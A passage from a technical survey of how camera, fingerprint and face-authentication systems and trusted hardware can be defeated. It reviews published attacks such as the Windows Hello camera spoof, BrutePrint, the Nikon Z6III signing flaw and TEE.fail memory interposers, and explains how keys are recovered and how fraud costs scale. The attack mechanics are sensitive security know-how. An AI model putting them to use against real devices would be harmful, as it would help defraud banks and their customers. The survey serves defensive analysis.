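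Jang built only part of this design. The prototype connected a small camera module to a programmable chip, which computed the tags, and a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, which received them. The chip took about 10 million clock cycles to compute the tag for one frame of 1,920 by 1,232 pixels. At 30 frames per second, this requires

10,000,000 × 30 = 300,000,000 cycles per second

or a clock speed of 300 MHz, which was more than the circuit could manage. Jang concluded that real-time protection needs dedicated cryptographic hardware.

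The problem may have been this particular circuit. It used AES-CMAC, which divides the data into 16-byte blocks and processes them in a chain:

stateᵢ = AES(k, stateᵢ₋₁ ⊕ blockᵢ)

Here ⊕ combines two blocks bit by bit, and each step has to wait for the previous one. At 10 bits per pixel, a frame has about 185,000 blocks, so the circuit spent about 54 cycles on each. AES with a 128-bit key has ten rounds. A circuit that completes one round per cycle would need about 11 cycles per block, so it could keep up at about 61 MHz.

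The prototype's Raspberry Pi camera receiver also didn't properly support the packet types Jang wanted to use for the tags, so Jang had to send the tags labelled as image data. Sensors and processors from different makers need a common format, and the MIPI Alliance released one in October 2024. As Jang summarises it, one specification covers how components authenticate each other and start a secure session. Another defines how the tags travel, either with every packet or in separate packets added to each frame. A third sets the cryptography, with an "efficiency" option that uses AES-CMAC and only detects changes, and a "performance" option that can also encrypt the picture and uses AES-GMAC, which can process many blocks at once.

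The MIPI Alliance wrote these specifications mainly for cars, where driver-assistance systems need real images of the road. They let the processor authenticate the sensor, but don't give anyone outside the device a way to check the picture, so a phone would still need an enclave or similar hardware to sign the picture for the bank. Jang says the company Truepic has already combined Qualcomm's enclave with a secure path through the image processor to produce authenticated photos on phones.

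Authenticating the sensor could also protect the processor from attack. Noori and Shepherd cite a flaw in Bosch's sensor software, disclosed in August 2026, in which a malformed reply from a fake sensor could read and corrupt the device's memory.

### Windows Hello and an external camera

In 2021 Omer Tsarfati, a researcher at the security company CyberArk, showed that Windows Hello would accept pictures from an untrusted camera. Windows Hello uses infrared cameras, partly because ordinary prints and screens look wrong in infrared. Tsarfati built a USB device that a Windows 10 computer recognised as a camera with colour and infrared sensors, and used it to send prepared pictures. An infrared picture of the owner was enough to log in. The colour pictures could show anything, even a cartoon character, because Windows Hello relied on infrared alone.

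The infrared check was meant to detect fake faces in front of a real camera, but in this attack the camera was fake. The attacker needed physical access to the computer and a suitable infrared picture of its owner.

Microsoft released a security update in July 2021 and pointed customers to Enhanced Sign-in Security (ESS). In CyberArk's early tests, ESS reduced the risk, but only on computers with compatible cameras.

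### Fingerprint readers in three laptops

In 2023 Microsoft commissioned the security company Blackwing Intelligence to test the fingerprint readers of three laptops. Each reader compared the finger with a template on its own chip, so only the result had to reach Windows. Microsoft's Secure Device Connection Protocol (SDCP) protects this result with a device certificate, a shared secret and a nonce. Blackwing's Jesse D'Aguanno and Timo Teräs bypassed fingerprint login on all three laptops.

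| Computer | Maker of the reader | SDCP | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dell Inspiron 15 | Goodix | On in Windows | An unprotected message could switch the reader to other templates |
| Lenovo ThinkPad T14 | Synaptics | Supported but switched off | The substitute protection relied on a key derived from the laptop's model and serial number |
| Microsoft Surface Pro X keyboard | ELAN | Not supported | Another USB device could pose as the reader and report a match |

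The Dell result is the most worrying because SDCP was on. The reader kept separate templates for Windows and Linux, and enrolment under Linux did not use the protocol. The researchers made the reader use the Linux templates during a Windows login and got a properly authenticated match for the wrong person. The message that selected the templates was unprotected, so the attack needed neither a false fingerprint image nor a broken key.

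All three attacks required physical access to a computer whose owner had already set up fingerprint login. Blackwing recommended that manufacturers turn SDCP on and have experts audit their use of it. It also warned that SDCP covers only a small part of what a reader does. The factory certificate that ESS requires should stop a USB device from posing as a reader, but wouldn't by itself prevent a genuine reader from using the wrong templates.

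### BrutePrint and the value of an encrypted link

On many phones, the fingerprint reader sends an image to the main processor, where protected software compares it with the template. In *BrutePrint* (2023), Yu Chen of Tencent and Yiling He of Zhejiang University tested whether an attacker with physical access to the phone could replace that image. They used six Android phones, two Huawei phones running HarmonyOS, and two iPhones.

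The eight Android and Huawei phones sent fingerprint data over an unencrypted link, and the researchers could inject images on all of them. The iPhones encrypted the link, and injection failed. Flaws in how the phones counted failed attempts also allowed unlimited attempts on the eight phones, but only 15 on the iPhones, where the usual limit is five.

If each image has an independent chance p of matching, the chance that at least one of n images matches is

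1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1 in 50,000 chance of success, an attacker has about a 0.01% chance of getting in within five attempts, about 0.03% within 15, and about 63% within 50,000. At one attempt per second, 50,000 attempts take about 14 hours. Chen and He put the time to unlock the vulnerable phones at 2.9 to 13.9 hours with one finger enrolled, and under three hours with the maximum number enrolled.

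The attack therefore relied on two failures, a faulty count of attempts and an unencrypted sensor link. An accurate count would have stopped it after a few attempts, even without encryption. The iPhones' count was also faulty, but their encrypted link kept injected images out. The iPhones differed from the other phones in many ways, so this was not a controlled comparison, but encryption directly explains why the injected images failed. Chen and He recommended fixing both failures. Noori and Shepherd cite a separate 2023 study that also manipulated the sensor link to get past the limit on fingerprint attempts.

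### The Nikon Z6III

An attacker may not need the cable if the device has an ordinary function that takes in other data and signs it with its signing key, as Nikon's Z6III camera did.

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released firmware 2.00 for the Z6III, which let owners sign their pictures under the C2PA standard. Nikon aimed the service mainly at media organisations and creators who need a high level of trust in their pictures. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025), the function was formally a beta but already available to the public.

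Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack had found a way to make the camera sign a picture it had not taken. Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III* (2025) contains Horshack's report. The problem was multiple exposure, an artistic function that blends several pictures into one. It can use a raw file already on the memory card as one of the pictures, and the camera did not check which device had made that file. It signed

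x = B(a, S(scene, noise))

where B is the blending function, S is what the sensor does with the light, and a is the stored file. An attacker could choose a, and the signed picture could consist almost entirely of it.

Horshack first used a picture from another Z6III that didn't have the signing function. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* reports that within a few weeks, the camera had also signed an AI-generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane. This was an exact digital copy of the AI image, not a photograph of a screen. Nobody had stolen the key or broken the signature scheme.

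Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service the next day. It later emailed registered users that it was invalidating every certificate issued since the launch, so pictures that photographers had signed honestly in those nine days also lost their proof of origin. This was probably unavoidable, because a valid signature couldn't show whether the camera had taken the picture or copied it from a stored file.

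Suspending the service stopped new cameras from getting certificates, but cameras that already had one could keep signing until they next connected to Nikon's cloud service. According to Nikon's manual, a camera that hasn't reconnected after a revocation will still show its certificate as valid. The available checking tools also didn't look for revoked certificates by default, so they kept approving Horshack's pictures. When Horshack turned that check on, the pictures failed. Horshack asked the developers of one widely used tool to make it the default. Nikon couldn't require the check in other people's tools, but a bank can require it in its own software.

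Any function that can reach a signing key can fail in the same way. A camera might also convert old raw files, crop pictures or combine several into one, and a sensor might have a test mode that produces artificial patterns. If even one of these functions accepts outside data and has the result signed under the same claim, an attacker can use it. Z System User's *Content Inauthentication* argues that such a system must be completely secure against edge cases, even those most people would never attempt.

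The safest design would give the key only to a function that signs new readings and does nothing else. PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* suggests disabling signing for multiple exposures as one possible fix. A more flexible option is to require a valid signature on every stored file the camera combines, and to record in the new signature how it combined them. A bank could then accept only a single new capture.

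Nikon promised to announce on its cloud website when the service resumed, but it appears not to have done so by early December 2026. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (October 2026) lists changes including new lens support and fixes for exposure and autofocus problems, but none involving C2PA or multiple exposure. Nikon may have made an unlisted change, but more than a year after the suspension it had not publicly shown that it had fixed the flaw.

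### From the sensor's controller to the processor's registers

SensorGuard-RV moves most of the work from software into fixed circuits, so fewer functions can interfere with a reading. Noori and Shepherd, of Durham University, built it on a programmable chip with a small processor and an accelerometer, a sensor that measures movement. It protects each reading until the reading reaches a register, a small storage location where the processor gets numbers for its calculations.

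1. Trusted software sets up the sensor, then gives control of it to a dedicated circuit. No software can take control back until the device resets.
2. The circuit reads the sensor, then encrypts the reading and adds an authentication tag before placing it where software can reach it.
3. Ordinary software copies the protected packet through memory.
4. A new processor instruction checks the tag, decrypts the reading and puts it in a register only if the packet is valid and new.

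Each packet contains a sequence number s, the encrypted reading C and the tag T. The encryption uses the nonce

N = E ∥ s

where E is a random number that the hardware draws after each reset and never shows to software. If the processor last accepted packet 41, it will reject another copy of packet 41. If an attacker changes the number to 42, the nonce changes and the tag no longer fits. A packet recorded before a reset fails because E is different.

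The prototype took 10,000 readings in a row without an error and rejected packets with altered tags. A reading reached the register in 5,191 clock cycles, or about 52 microseconds. Encryption and decryption took 30 of these cycles, while reading the sensor took 4,901. The system handled 5.3% more readings per second than ordinary software, probably because the dedicated circuit removed slow software steps. Noori and Shepherd note that they changed the sensor-reading method and the cryptography together, so they can't separate the effects of the two. Estimated power use rose from 118 to 368 milliwatts.

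The design assumes that the sensor and the wires connecting it to the circuit are secure, although the paper's subtitle describes the protection as "sensor-to-register". An attacker who replaced the sensor or injected data on those wires could still get false readings accepted. The design protects only the part of the path after those wires, so it doesn't solve the problem that Jang describes on camera cables or the one that BrutePrint exposed on phones.

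The prototype would also need large changes to handle a picture of a face. Each packet turns four bytes of data into 24, so a 15-megabyte raw picture would become 90 megabytes. At its current speed, copying and checking the packets would take about ten seconds. Larger packets would be much more efficient, but the encryption circuits and the new instruction would have to support them.

SensorGuard-RV gives a remote bank no signature to check, because it uses a secret key shared between two parts of the same chip. Its sequence numbers also show the order of readings but not their age, so software could hold back a valid reading and deliver it later. A phone could protect the cable with an authenticated camera link and data inside the processor with a circuit like this one, but it would still have to sign the result together with the bank's nonce.

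## Whether signing keys and enclaves hold against physical attack

A sensor that signs only its own fresh readings gives no protection once an attacker has copied its key. The attacker's program can sign any file together with the bank's latest nonce, and all the bank's checks will pass. An enclave fails in much the same way if someone can read its memory or forge its attestation. Both risks depend on who has the hardware and how long they can work on it undisturbed.

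### A phone at home and a server in a data centre

A fraudster who wants a phone's signing key can buy the phone, take it apart in private, and buy another if the first one breaks. A successful attack normally yields one device's key. If the key is in a secure element, the attacker has to get into the chip with laboratory equipment or find a flaw in its software.

A server that runs a face matcher is usually in a guarded building, so the main physical threat is an insider, such as a technician or contractor. The reward may be much larger, because the server may process every customer's template. The hardware is also easier to attack once someone reaches it, because a server enclave keeps most of its data outside the processor, in ordinary memory modules that a technician can unplug by hand.

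An attack on one kind of hardware may not work on another. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) describe an attack on server memory and say that owners of everyday phones and laptops don't need to worry about it.

### Three attacks on server memory in 2025

Server processors encrypt an enclave's data before writing it to memory, so someone who taps the memory modules should see only scrambled data. In autumn 2025, two research teams published three attacks that defeat this protection with an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot. The table shows what the attacks achieved on DDR4 memory and the newer DDR5.

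| Attack | Protected hardware affected | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | About $50 | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Under $1,000 | An SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | The Intel key that certifies attestation keys, and a signing key from an AMD virtual machine |

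TDX and SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share one physical server. According to Intel (2025), Battering RAM redirects memory addresses, which gave the researchers read and write access to SGX-protected memory. WireTap only observes memory traffic. TEE.fail, which is also passive, extended the WireTap attack to Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6.

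*TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies a major cause common to Battering RAM and TEE.fail. The processor encrypts data m at address a with key k as

C = E(k, a, m)

so the same data at the same address always gives the same result. An observer cannot decrypt C but can recognise it when it appears again.

That is enough to recover a signing key. In the ECDSA signature scheme, the signer chooses a secret number u for each signature and calculates

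s = (h + rd) / u

where d is the private key, h comes from the message, and r and s make up the signature. The arithmetic is modulo a fixed large number. The signing program handles u a few bits at a time, and for each group of bits it fetches an entry from a small table in memory. By recognising the encrypted entries, the observer learns u and can solve for the key:

d = (su − h) / r

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) recovered an Intel key by observing a single signing operation. They tapped the memory bus for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment, though an earlier estimate had put the cost at about $170,000. In the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an engineer at Ritual, a company that builds on such hardware, puts the extraction time at under 45 minutes for the WireTap attack and about 15 minutes for TEE.fail.

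The version of SGX in ordinary PCs resisted this kind of attack because its encryption changed with every write. Intel dropped this protection when it increased the memory SGX could encrypt from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't fix current processors with an update, because the encryption circuit is part of the chip.

### How a stolen key makes a false enclave pass

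Each Intel server processor has a provisioning key with a certificate from Intel. An Intel enclave uses this key to certify attestation keys, which sign reports on other enclaves. Chuang and colleagues extracted a provisioning key, used it to certify attestation keys they had made themselves, and could then sign any report they liked on any computer.

Suppose a bank hires a company to run its face matcher, and sends templates only to an enclave whose attestation contains the hash of the approved program. The company extracts the provisioning key from one server and runs an altered matcher on another, outside any enclave. It then signs a report containing the approved hash and the bank's nonce, so the bank sends its templates to the altered matcher, which can copy them and accept any face.

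The nonce doesn't help because the operator signs a new report each time. Requiring up-to-date software doesn't help either, since Chuang and colleagues took their key from a machine with Intel's best trust status, "UpToDate". The WireTap team similarly concluded that a stolen key lets an attacker "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025).

### Whether physical attack is out of scope

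Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) restates that the company considers such physical attacks out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also places them out of scope and says that AMD plans no mitigations.

This is reasonable for a bank that runs the matcher on its own servers and trusts its staff. Large data centres have guards, cameras and several layers of access control, and someone might notice an interposer being installed. But cloud companies also sell enclaves to customers who want protection from the cloud company itself, whose staff can open the servers. De Meulemeester and colleagues list three routes to the hardware: a rogue insider, tampering during delivery, and access compelled by a government.

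Researchers disclosed the DDRop attack in September 2026. It requires $159 of parts and brief physical access, once, after which the attacker works entirely in software. The attack works because the processor cannot verify that encrypted data in memory is current. An interposer between the processor and memory drops selected writes, so the processor later reads an old value that still decrypts correctly. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the researchers call it the first active attack of this kind on DDR5 servers.

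De Meulemeester and colleagues used it on Intel TDX to overwrite the recorded hash of the software their own virtual machine had started with. Intel's firmware then used the genuine key to sign a report containing the false hash, so they didn't need to steal a key. TDX's optional stronger integrity mode doesn't prevent this forgery.

### Attacks that don't need physical access

Guards cannot stop an attack that works entirely in software, and researchers published several of these against AMD's SEV-SNP in 2026. One of them, *Mior* (2026), diverts the memory traffic of AMD's security processor to a device the attacker controls, which leaves important protections switched off. According to the paper, software that controls the server can then alter protected virtual machines or forge valid attestation reports. *SKYFALL* describes another, which lets privileged software read data from protected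 virtual machines through traces left in the processor's cache.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, attacked the secret from which an AMD chip derives its attestation keys. AMD fixes this secret in the chip at the factory, and the design is supposed to let a chip recover from flaws in old firmware. In simplified form, firmware version v receives

s_v = H(H(… H(root secret) …))

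where H is a hash function that the chip applies 255 − v times. Someone who breaks version 10 can hash its secret once more to get the secret for version 9, but can't reverse the hash to get the one for version 11. A bank can therefore require version 11 and ignore reports signed with a key stolen from version 10.

Shen and Qin extracted the root secret from EPYC Milan, the first AMD server processors with SEV-SNP. They ran their own code on old firmware and then exploited missing write protection on the part of the chip that stores the secret. From the root secret they could calculate the key for any firmware version, including versions AMD hadn't released yet.

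AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. This answer is weak because AMD designed the chain of hashes so that a flaw in old firmware would not endanger newer versions. The disclosed flaw is in startup code that AMD cannot change after manufacture. A cautious bank would stop accepting attestations from these processors unless it knew who controlled the machine.

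### Tying an attestation to a place

Permanently fixing the memory attacks requires new processors. Until then, a verifier can ask for evidence of where the server is and who looks after it. Chuang and colleagues recommend location checks or, more strictly, a list of individual processors known to be in secure buildings.

A bank that owns its servers can easily make such a list. An attacker would then have to reach one of the listed machines, because a key stolen from any other server would be useless. In the cloud, the bank needs the provider's help. According to the post by Ritual's engineer, an Intel TDX report from Google's cloud showed genuine hardware and approved firmware, but carried no signature from Google confirming that the machine was in its data centre. Intel has published a format, Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which an operator signs a statement that it controls a particular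 processor, but the tools were not yet available when the post appeared. *TEE Anchor* similarly proposes that an organisation endorse its own machines.

These measures shift some of the trust from the chip maker to the operator without strengthening memory encryption, so they give little protection if the operator is the attacker.

### Signing keys on phones

Phone keys can also leak without anyone opening a chip. In 2022 Alon Shakevsky, Eyal Ronen and Avishai Wool of Tel Aviv University published a study of Samsung's key storage, which they estimated had put about 100 million Galaxy phones at risk. Protected software encrypted the keys and gave the encrypted copies to Android to store. The encryption needed a different starting value each time, but the design let an attacker who controlled Android choose it. Encrypting two keys P₁ and P₂ with the same value gives

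C₁ = P₁ ⊕ K and C₂ = P₂ ⊕ K

where K is the same mask in both cases and ⊕ combines them bit by bit. An attacker who already knows P₁ can then calculate P₂ as C₁ ⊕ C₂ ⊕ P₁. Some newer models had a better format but could be made to use the old one. Samsung released fixes in 2021. The hardware boundary held throughout, and the keys escaped because of how the protected software used its encryption.

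Android's attestation keys had a different weakness. Factories used to install the same key in batches of phones, typically about 100,000, so that websites couldn't use the key to track one person. Some of these keys leaked, and people used them to make modified phones pass as untouched ones. Google can revoke a leaked key, but this also affects every honest owner whose phone has it.

Google therefore introduced remote provisioning, which was optional in Android 12 and required for phones that launched with Android 13. Each phone generates its own key pair, and the maker registers the public key with Google. Google's servers later issue short-lived certificates for attestation keys that the phone creates. A stolen attestation key becomes useless when its certificate expires, and Google can refuse to issue new certificates to a phone it suspects has been compromised. Someone who extracted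 the private key from that original pair could keep requesting certificates until Google noticed.

Older phones with factory keys remain in use. Google scheduled a new attestation root key for remotely provisioned phones from early 2026, while phones with factory keys stay on the old one. A bank could use the root key to tell the two groups apart and allow only smaller payments from phones with factory keys.

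### Which device answered

Even if nobody can extract a key, attestation can prove that some genuine device produced a reply without proving that it was the one the verifier meant to check (De Oliveira Nunes, Ding and Tsudik, 2020, *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem*).

Suppose a customer brings a new phone to a bank branch to register it. Malware on the phone forwards the bank's request to the attacker's phone, which has a genuine secure chip. The chip signs the request's nonce with its own key, and the malware passes the answer back to the bank. The bank receives a valid certificate and a fresh signature, so it registers the attacker's phone as the customer's. Connecting the customer's phone to the bank's computer with a cable wouldn't help, because the malware controls what the phone sends.

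The bank can avoid this problem at later logins if it registered the right key, because it can reject all others. This is harder with schemes that protect privacy by not giving each device a permanent identity. In an older Intel scheme that Ménétrey and colleagues describe, a signature identifies only a group of processors.

Some protocols measure the reply time to detect a distant device, which should take longer to answer. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues explain that such protocols tolerate errors of only a few nanoseconds, while the time a chip needs to sign varies far more. A variation of 10 microseconds could hide the time a radio signal takes to travel to a device 1.5 kilometres away and back.

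One proposal is to use a fingerprint as the challenge. The customer touches the bank's scanner and then the phone's reader. The scanner uses the fingerprint to hide a random secret, and only a chip that receives the same fingerprint can recover it. The attacker's chip doesn't receive the customer's fingerprint, so it can't recover the secret and answer the challenge.

The method, a fuzzy vault, hides the secret in a curve. If the secret is the numbers 3 and 2, for example, the curve is the line y = 3 + 2x. For a fingerprint with features at 1, 4 and 6, the scanner calculates the points (1, 5), (4, 11) and (6, 15). It mixes them with false points such as (2, 12) and (5, 9), and sends them all to the phone. A second scan that finds only the features at 4 and 6 still picks out two correct points. The line through them has slope (15 − 11) / (6 − 4) = 2 and intercept 11 − 2 × 4 = 3, which recovers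 the secret. Real systems use more complex curves and many more false points.

The bank doesn't need the customer's fingerprint on file, and the customer can use a different finger each time. An attacker with a copy of the finger used could defeat the method, though. The method also assumes that nobody can alter the connection between the phone's fingerprint reader and its protected hardware, but the BrutePrint attack later did so on eight phones, using physical access to them. For a remote bank, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues suggest using an already registered device as the scanner, so a customer who still had the old phone could use it to introduce the new one.

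Servers have a similar problem. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that when a connection combines encryption with attestation, a client could verify a legitimate server but encrypt its data for a malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. A bank's app that relied on such a connection might check the correct enclave and then send the selfie to another machine.

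### The cost of each fraud

Ryan (2026), in *The Birthmark Standard*, proposes a system for authenticating news photographs and assumes that extracting one camera's key would cost about $100,000. Ryan concludes that extraction could be worthwhile against a single important target but not for mass fraud, because extracting keys from thousands of devices would cost tens of millions of dollars or more.

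The conclusion holds only if the attacker needs a new device for each fraud. Once a program has the key, it can keep signing until someone revokes it. If extraction costs E dollars and the attacker commits r frauds a day for T days, then

cost per fraud = E / (rT)

An attacker who spends $100,000 to commit 1,000 frauds pays $100 for each. The table shows how rate limits and faster revocation change this cost, and includes a second price for an attacker who buys a leaked key or finds a cheap way to extract one.

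| Frauds per day | Days until revocation | Total frauds | Cost per fraud, $100,000 key | Cost per fraud, $1,000 key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | $100 | $1 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | $2,000 | $20 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | $20,000 | $200 |

If an average fraud brings in $1,500, limiting each device to five a day makes the $100,000 key unprofitable. The $1,000 key remains profitable even if it is revoked within a day. The attacker also has to find victims and get past presentation attack detection (PAD) and the matcher, so the true costs are higher. But much of the $100,000 probably pays for equipment and working out a method, so attacking a second phone of the same model should cost less.

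A rate limit works best if banks share their counts of attempts per key. If 50 banks each allow five attempts a day, an attacker can use one key to make 250 attempts a day. Privacy protections can also make counting harder. Ryan's cameras share encryption keys in groups of more than 1,000 cameras to keep photographers anonymous. Ryan writes in one place that extracting keys from a camera affects only that camera, and in another that it affects every camera that shares those keys. In the second case, the maker would have to send new keys to many honest owners before it could safely block the old ones.

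A copied key keeps working until someone detects the copying and revokes the key. Signatures made with the copy are indistinguishable from the sensor's own, so the bank may not learn of a fraud until a customer complains weeks later. The bank could look for earlier signs, such as one sensor appearing to work in two cities at once. It might also hold large payments from newly registered devices for a few days, which gives it time to detect fraud before the attacker receives the money.

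### A device key, a root key and past captures

The arithmetic above concerns one device's key. A thief who stole a maker's root key could certify any number of invented sensors. Rate limits would not help, because each fraud could come from an apparently new device. Revoking one invented sensor would not affect the next. The bank would have to stop trusting the root key, and with it every genuine device whose certificate depended on it.

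Makers can limit the damage by keeping the root key offline and using it only to certify a few intermediate keys, each for one factory or model. If an intermediate key leaks, they can revoke that one. (The root secret that Shen and Qin extracted belongs to a single AMD chip, so it does not let anyone certify other chips.)

Revoking a stolen key can also affect pictures that the genuine sensor signed before the theft. This matters little for an ordinary login, which the bank has already decided, but a bank may need a signed selfie years later to show who opened an account. A thief with the key can create a new picture and give it an old date. The bank can tell the genuine picture from the fake only if an independent service timestamped the genuine one when it was taken and the bank knows roughly when the key was stolen. Otherwise it has to doubt every picture from that sensor, as Nikon did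 when it revoked all the certificates its cameras had used.

In Ryan's design, by contrast, revocation blocks only future authentications, and nobody can remove earlier records. This preserves proof of origin for honest photographers' images, but also for forgeries registered before anyone noticed the theft. A bank could do better by keeping old records and attaching a warning to those from the period in doubt.

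### Signature algorithms age

An attacker who can break the signature algorithm can calculate a sensor's private key from its public key without opening the device, and can repeat this for every sensor that uses the same algorithm. If a manufacturer's root key also uses it, the attacker can forge certificates too.

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased AI models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected algorithms, so readers cannot tell from the statement whether any particular signing sensor is broken. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum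 computers. Both brought forward their own move to those standards to the first half of 2027.

A company can change its website's signature algorithm with a software update, but a camera at a passport gate may stay in place for a decade, and its sensor may have circuits for only one signature scheme. Post-quantum signatures are also larger. An ECDSA P-256 signature takes 64 bytes, while one made with ML-DSA-87, the post-quantum scheme in Apple's final signature on reference images, takes 4,627. The extra bytes are negligible next to a photograph, but the chip needs enough memory and computing power to produce the signature.

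Where the hardware can't change, a protected processor in the same phone could add a second signature with a newer algorithm. This would protect the picture after it reached that processor but not on the cable from the sensor. A bank can have a timestamp service sign stored pictures with a newer algorithm while the old one is still sound. For new logins, it needs a date after which it will refuse the old algorithm, because an attacker will choose the weakest algorithm the bank still accepts. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel's planned move from SGX to TDX will add post-quantum cryptography, but existing servers will stay in use for years.

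AI has also made it easier to find flaws in the software around the keys and to prove that small programs are free of certain flaws. In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. The firmware that signs a sensor's readings is a good candidate for such a proof because it can be short and has one clear task. But a proof about software does not cover the hardware it runs on. Chuang and colleagues used a leak from the memory bus to extract a key from signing code written to take the same time whatever the key.

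## Attacks that a genuine sensor will sign

Suppose the signing key is safe, the sensor signs only its own readings, and every check at the bank works as designed. The bank then knows that a certified sensor measured some scene a few seconds ago, but not what the scene was, because the sensor signs readings of a screen or a mask in the same way as readings of a face.

Some designers acknowledge this limit. *Semantic Non-Assembly* (Ryan, 2026), a paper on the privacy of the Birthmark system for news photographs, says the system verifies that content came from a registered device, but not that the scene was truthful or unstaged. A newspaper editor can check a suspicious photo against other evidence, such as witness accounts. A bank with a single selfie has to rely on presentation attack detection (PAD), the matcher, and whatever else the phone can measure.

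### Photos, masks and artificial fingers

The most useful recent independent figures on fake faces come from RIVR, the US Department of Homeland Security's test of remote identity checks. Biometric Update gives error rates for three of the best systems.

| System | Attacks accepted | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Identy.io (active) | 0% | About 6% |
| Idemia Public Security (active) | 3.3% | 4.8% |
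| Paravision (passive) | 1.7% | Under 0.5% |

Identy.io's system stopped every attack but exceeded RIVR's 5% threshold for rejecting genuine users. Idemia's met all the thresholds, which probably explains how Paravision could claim to have beaten the best active system. If a bank received 10,000 genuine selfies and 100 fakes like those in the test, Identy.io's system would stop all the fakes but turn away about 600 customers. Paravision's would let about two fakes through and turn away fewer than 50 customers. Most systems did much worse, and only two of the 11 other passive systems came close to the threshold for accepted attacks.

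A signing sensor doesn't improve any of these rates.

Artificial fingers are an older problem, and criminals have used them for payment fraud in India. In 2020 researchers at the security company Cisco Talos made fake fingers using 3D-printed moulds. The fakes failed on every Windows laptop tested, but worked about 80% of the time on the devices they could fool at all. Making a good mould was slow, so the method is better suited to targeting one person than thousands. NIST requires presentation attack detection (PAD) for faces but only recommends it for fingerprints, so a fingerprint system can follow NIST's rules and still rely on the matcher alone to reject a fake finger.

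A presentation attack can work without looking like a living person. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (2026) studies faces printed on clothing, which earlier work found highly effective against current face recognition. The recogniser compares whichever face the detector finds, and that may be the one on the shirt. The software can catch this by checking whether the detected face is where the person's head should be.

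### A photograph of a screen

After Apple published the design of Reference Image, InfoQ reported that developers on Hacker News and Reddit had objected that someone could use it to photograph a screen. An attacker could display an AI-generated picture on a good monitor, photograph it with an iPhone 18 Pro, and get a valid signature.

This is consistent with Apple's technical post, in which Apple guarantees a real photograph, captured by a real iPhone sensor at a specific time. A photograph of a monitor meets all of these conditions. Gregory notes that Apple doesn't specify whether its fraud analysis looks for photographs of screens, although specialist capture apps have looked for them for some time. The part of the analysis that Apple has described checks whether the raw data came from a genuine Apple sensor, and in this case it did.

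The signature is still useful, though the objection is right about what it proves. The Nikon Z6III signed an exact digital copy of an AI image, whereas a photograph of a screen is less exact, and the camera can check for signs of the screen in at least three ways.

**Depth.** A camera can project dots onto the scene and calculate distances from how far each dot appears to shift. For a camera with focal length f in pixels, at a distance b from the projector, a surface at distance Z shifts a dot by

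d = fb / Z

With a focal length f of 500 pixels and viewpoints b = 2.5 centimetres apart, a nose 40 centimetres away shifts by about 31 pixels between the two views, and an ear 50 centimetres away shifts by 25. On a flat screen facing the camera, every point shifts by the same amount. Face ID measures depth with projected dots, and Sony's authenticity system for professional cameras estimates it from the sensor's autofocus pixels.

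In 2023 researchers at Zhejiang University showed that projecting a pattern of light onto a flat photo could make a depth camera measure the shape of a face. They tested this attack, DepthFake, with 50 users on three commercial face-authentication services and one access-control device. The false depth passed 79.4% of the time, and the colour picture and depth together passed 59.4%. Face ID's device-specific pattern and random capture order should make the attack harder, but the researchers did not test Face ID.

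Ordinary screens give off very little near-infrared light, so a phone or monitor looks mostly dark in an infrared camera's image. Infrared cameras therefore protect well against screens, but not necessarily against paper. In 2017 the German company SySS fooled several versions of Windows Hello with a printed infrared photo of the owner. The newest versions at the time rejected the print on compatible hardware when a stricter anti-spoofing setting was on.

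**Recapture detection.** Software can also look for traces of the screen in the picture. If each screen pixel covers 1.05 sensor pixels, the two grids drift in and out of alignment and can create stripes about 21 sensor pixels wide. Finer screens and slight blur weaken the stripes.

Detectors can fail badly on unfamiliar material. In *Ghost Attack*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) displayed pictures of 100 people on a laptop, filmed the screen with an iPhone, and ran three PAD models on the recordings. The models classified between 90% and 95% of the frames as live people, even though the researchers had trained two of them on public collections that include attacks with screens. The researchers didn't present this as an attack, because they were using the recordings as stand-ins for real faces.

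Signed raw data could help recapture detection, because the bank would receive the fine detail that resizing for a face model destroys. The sensor module should also sign its depth map D along with the picture R, the nonce n and the metadata M:

σ = Sign(R ∥ D ∥ n ∥ M)

If the module signed only R, an attacker could take a genuine signed photograph of a screen and inject a false depth map to go with it. Face ID already signs its infrared images and depth maps together, while Reference Image works only with the phone's main camera.

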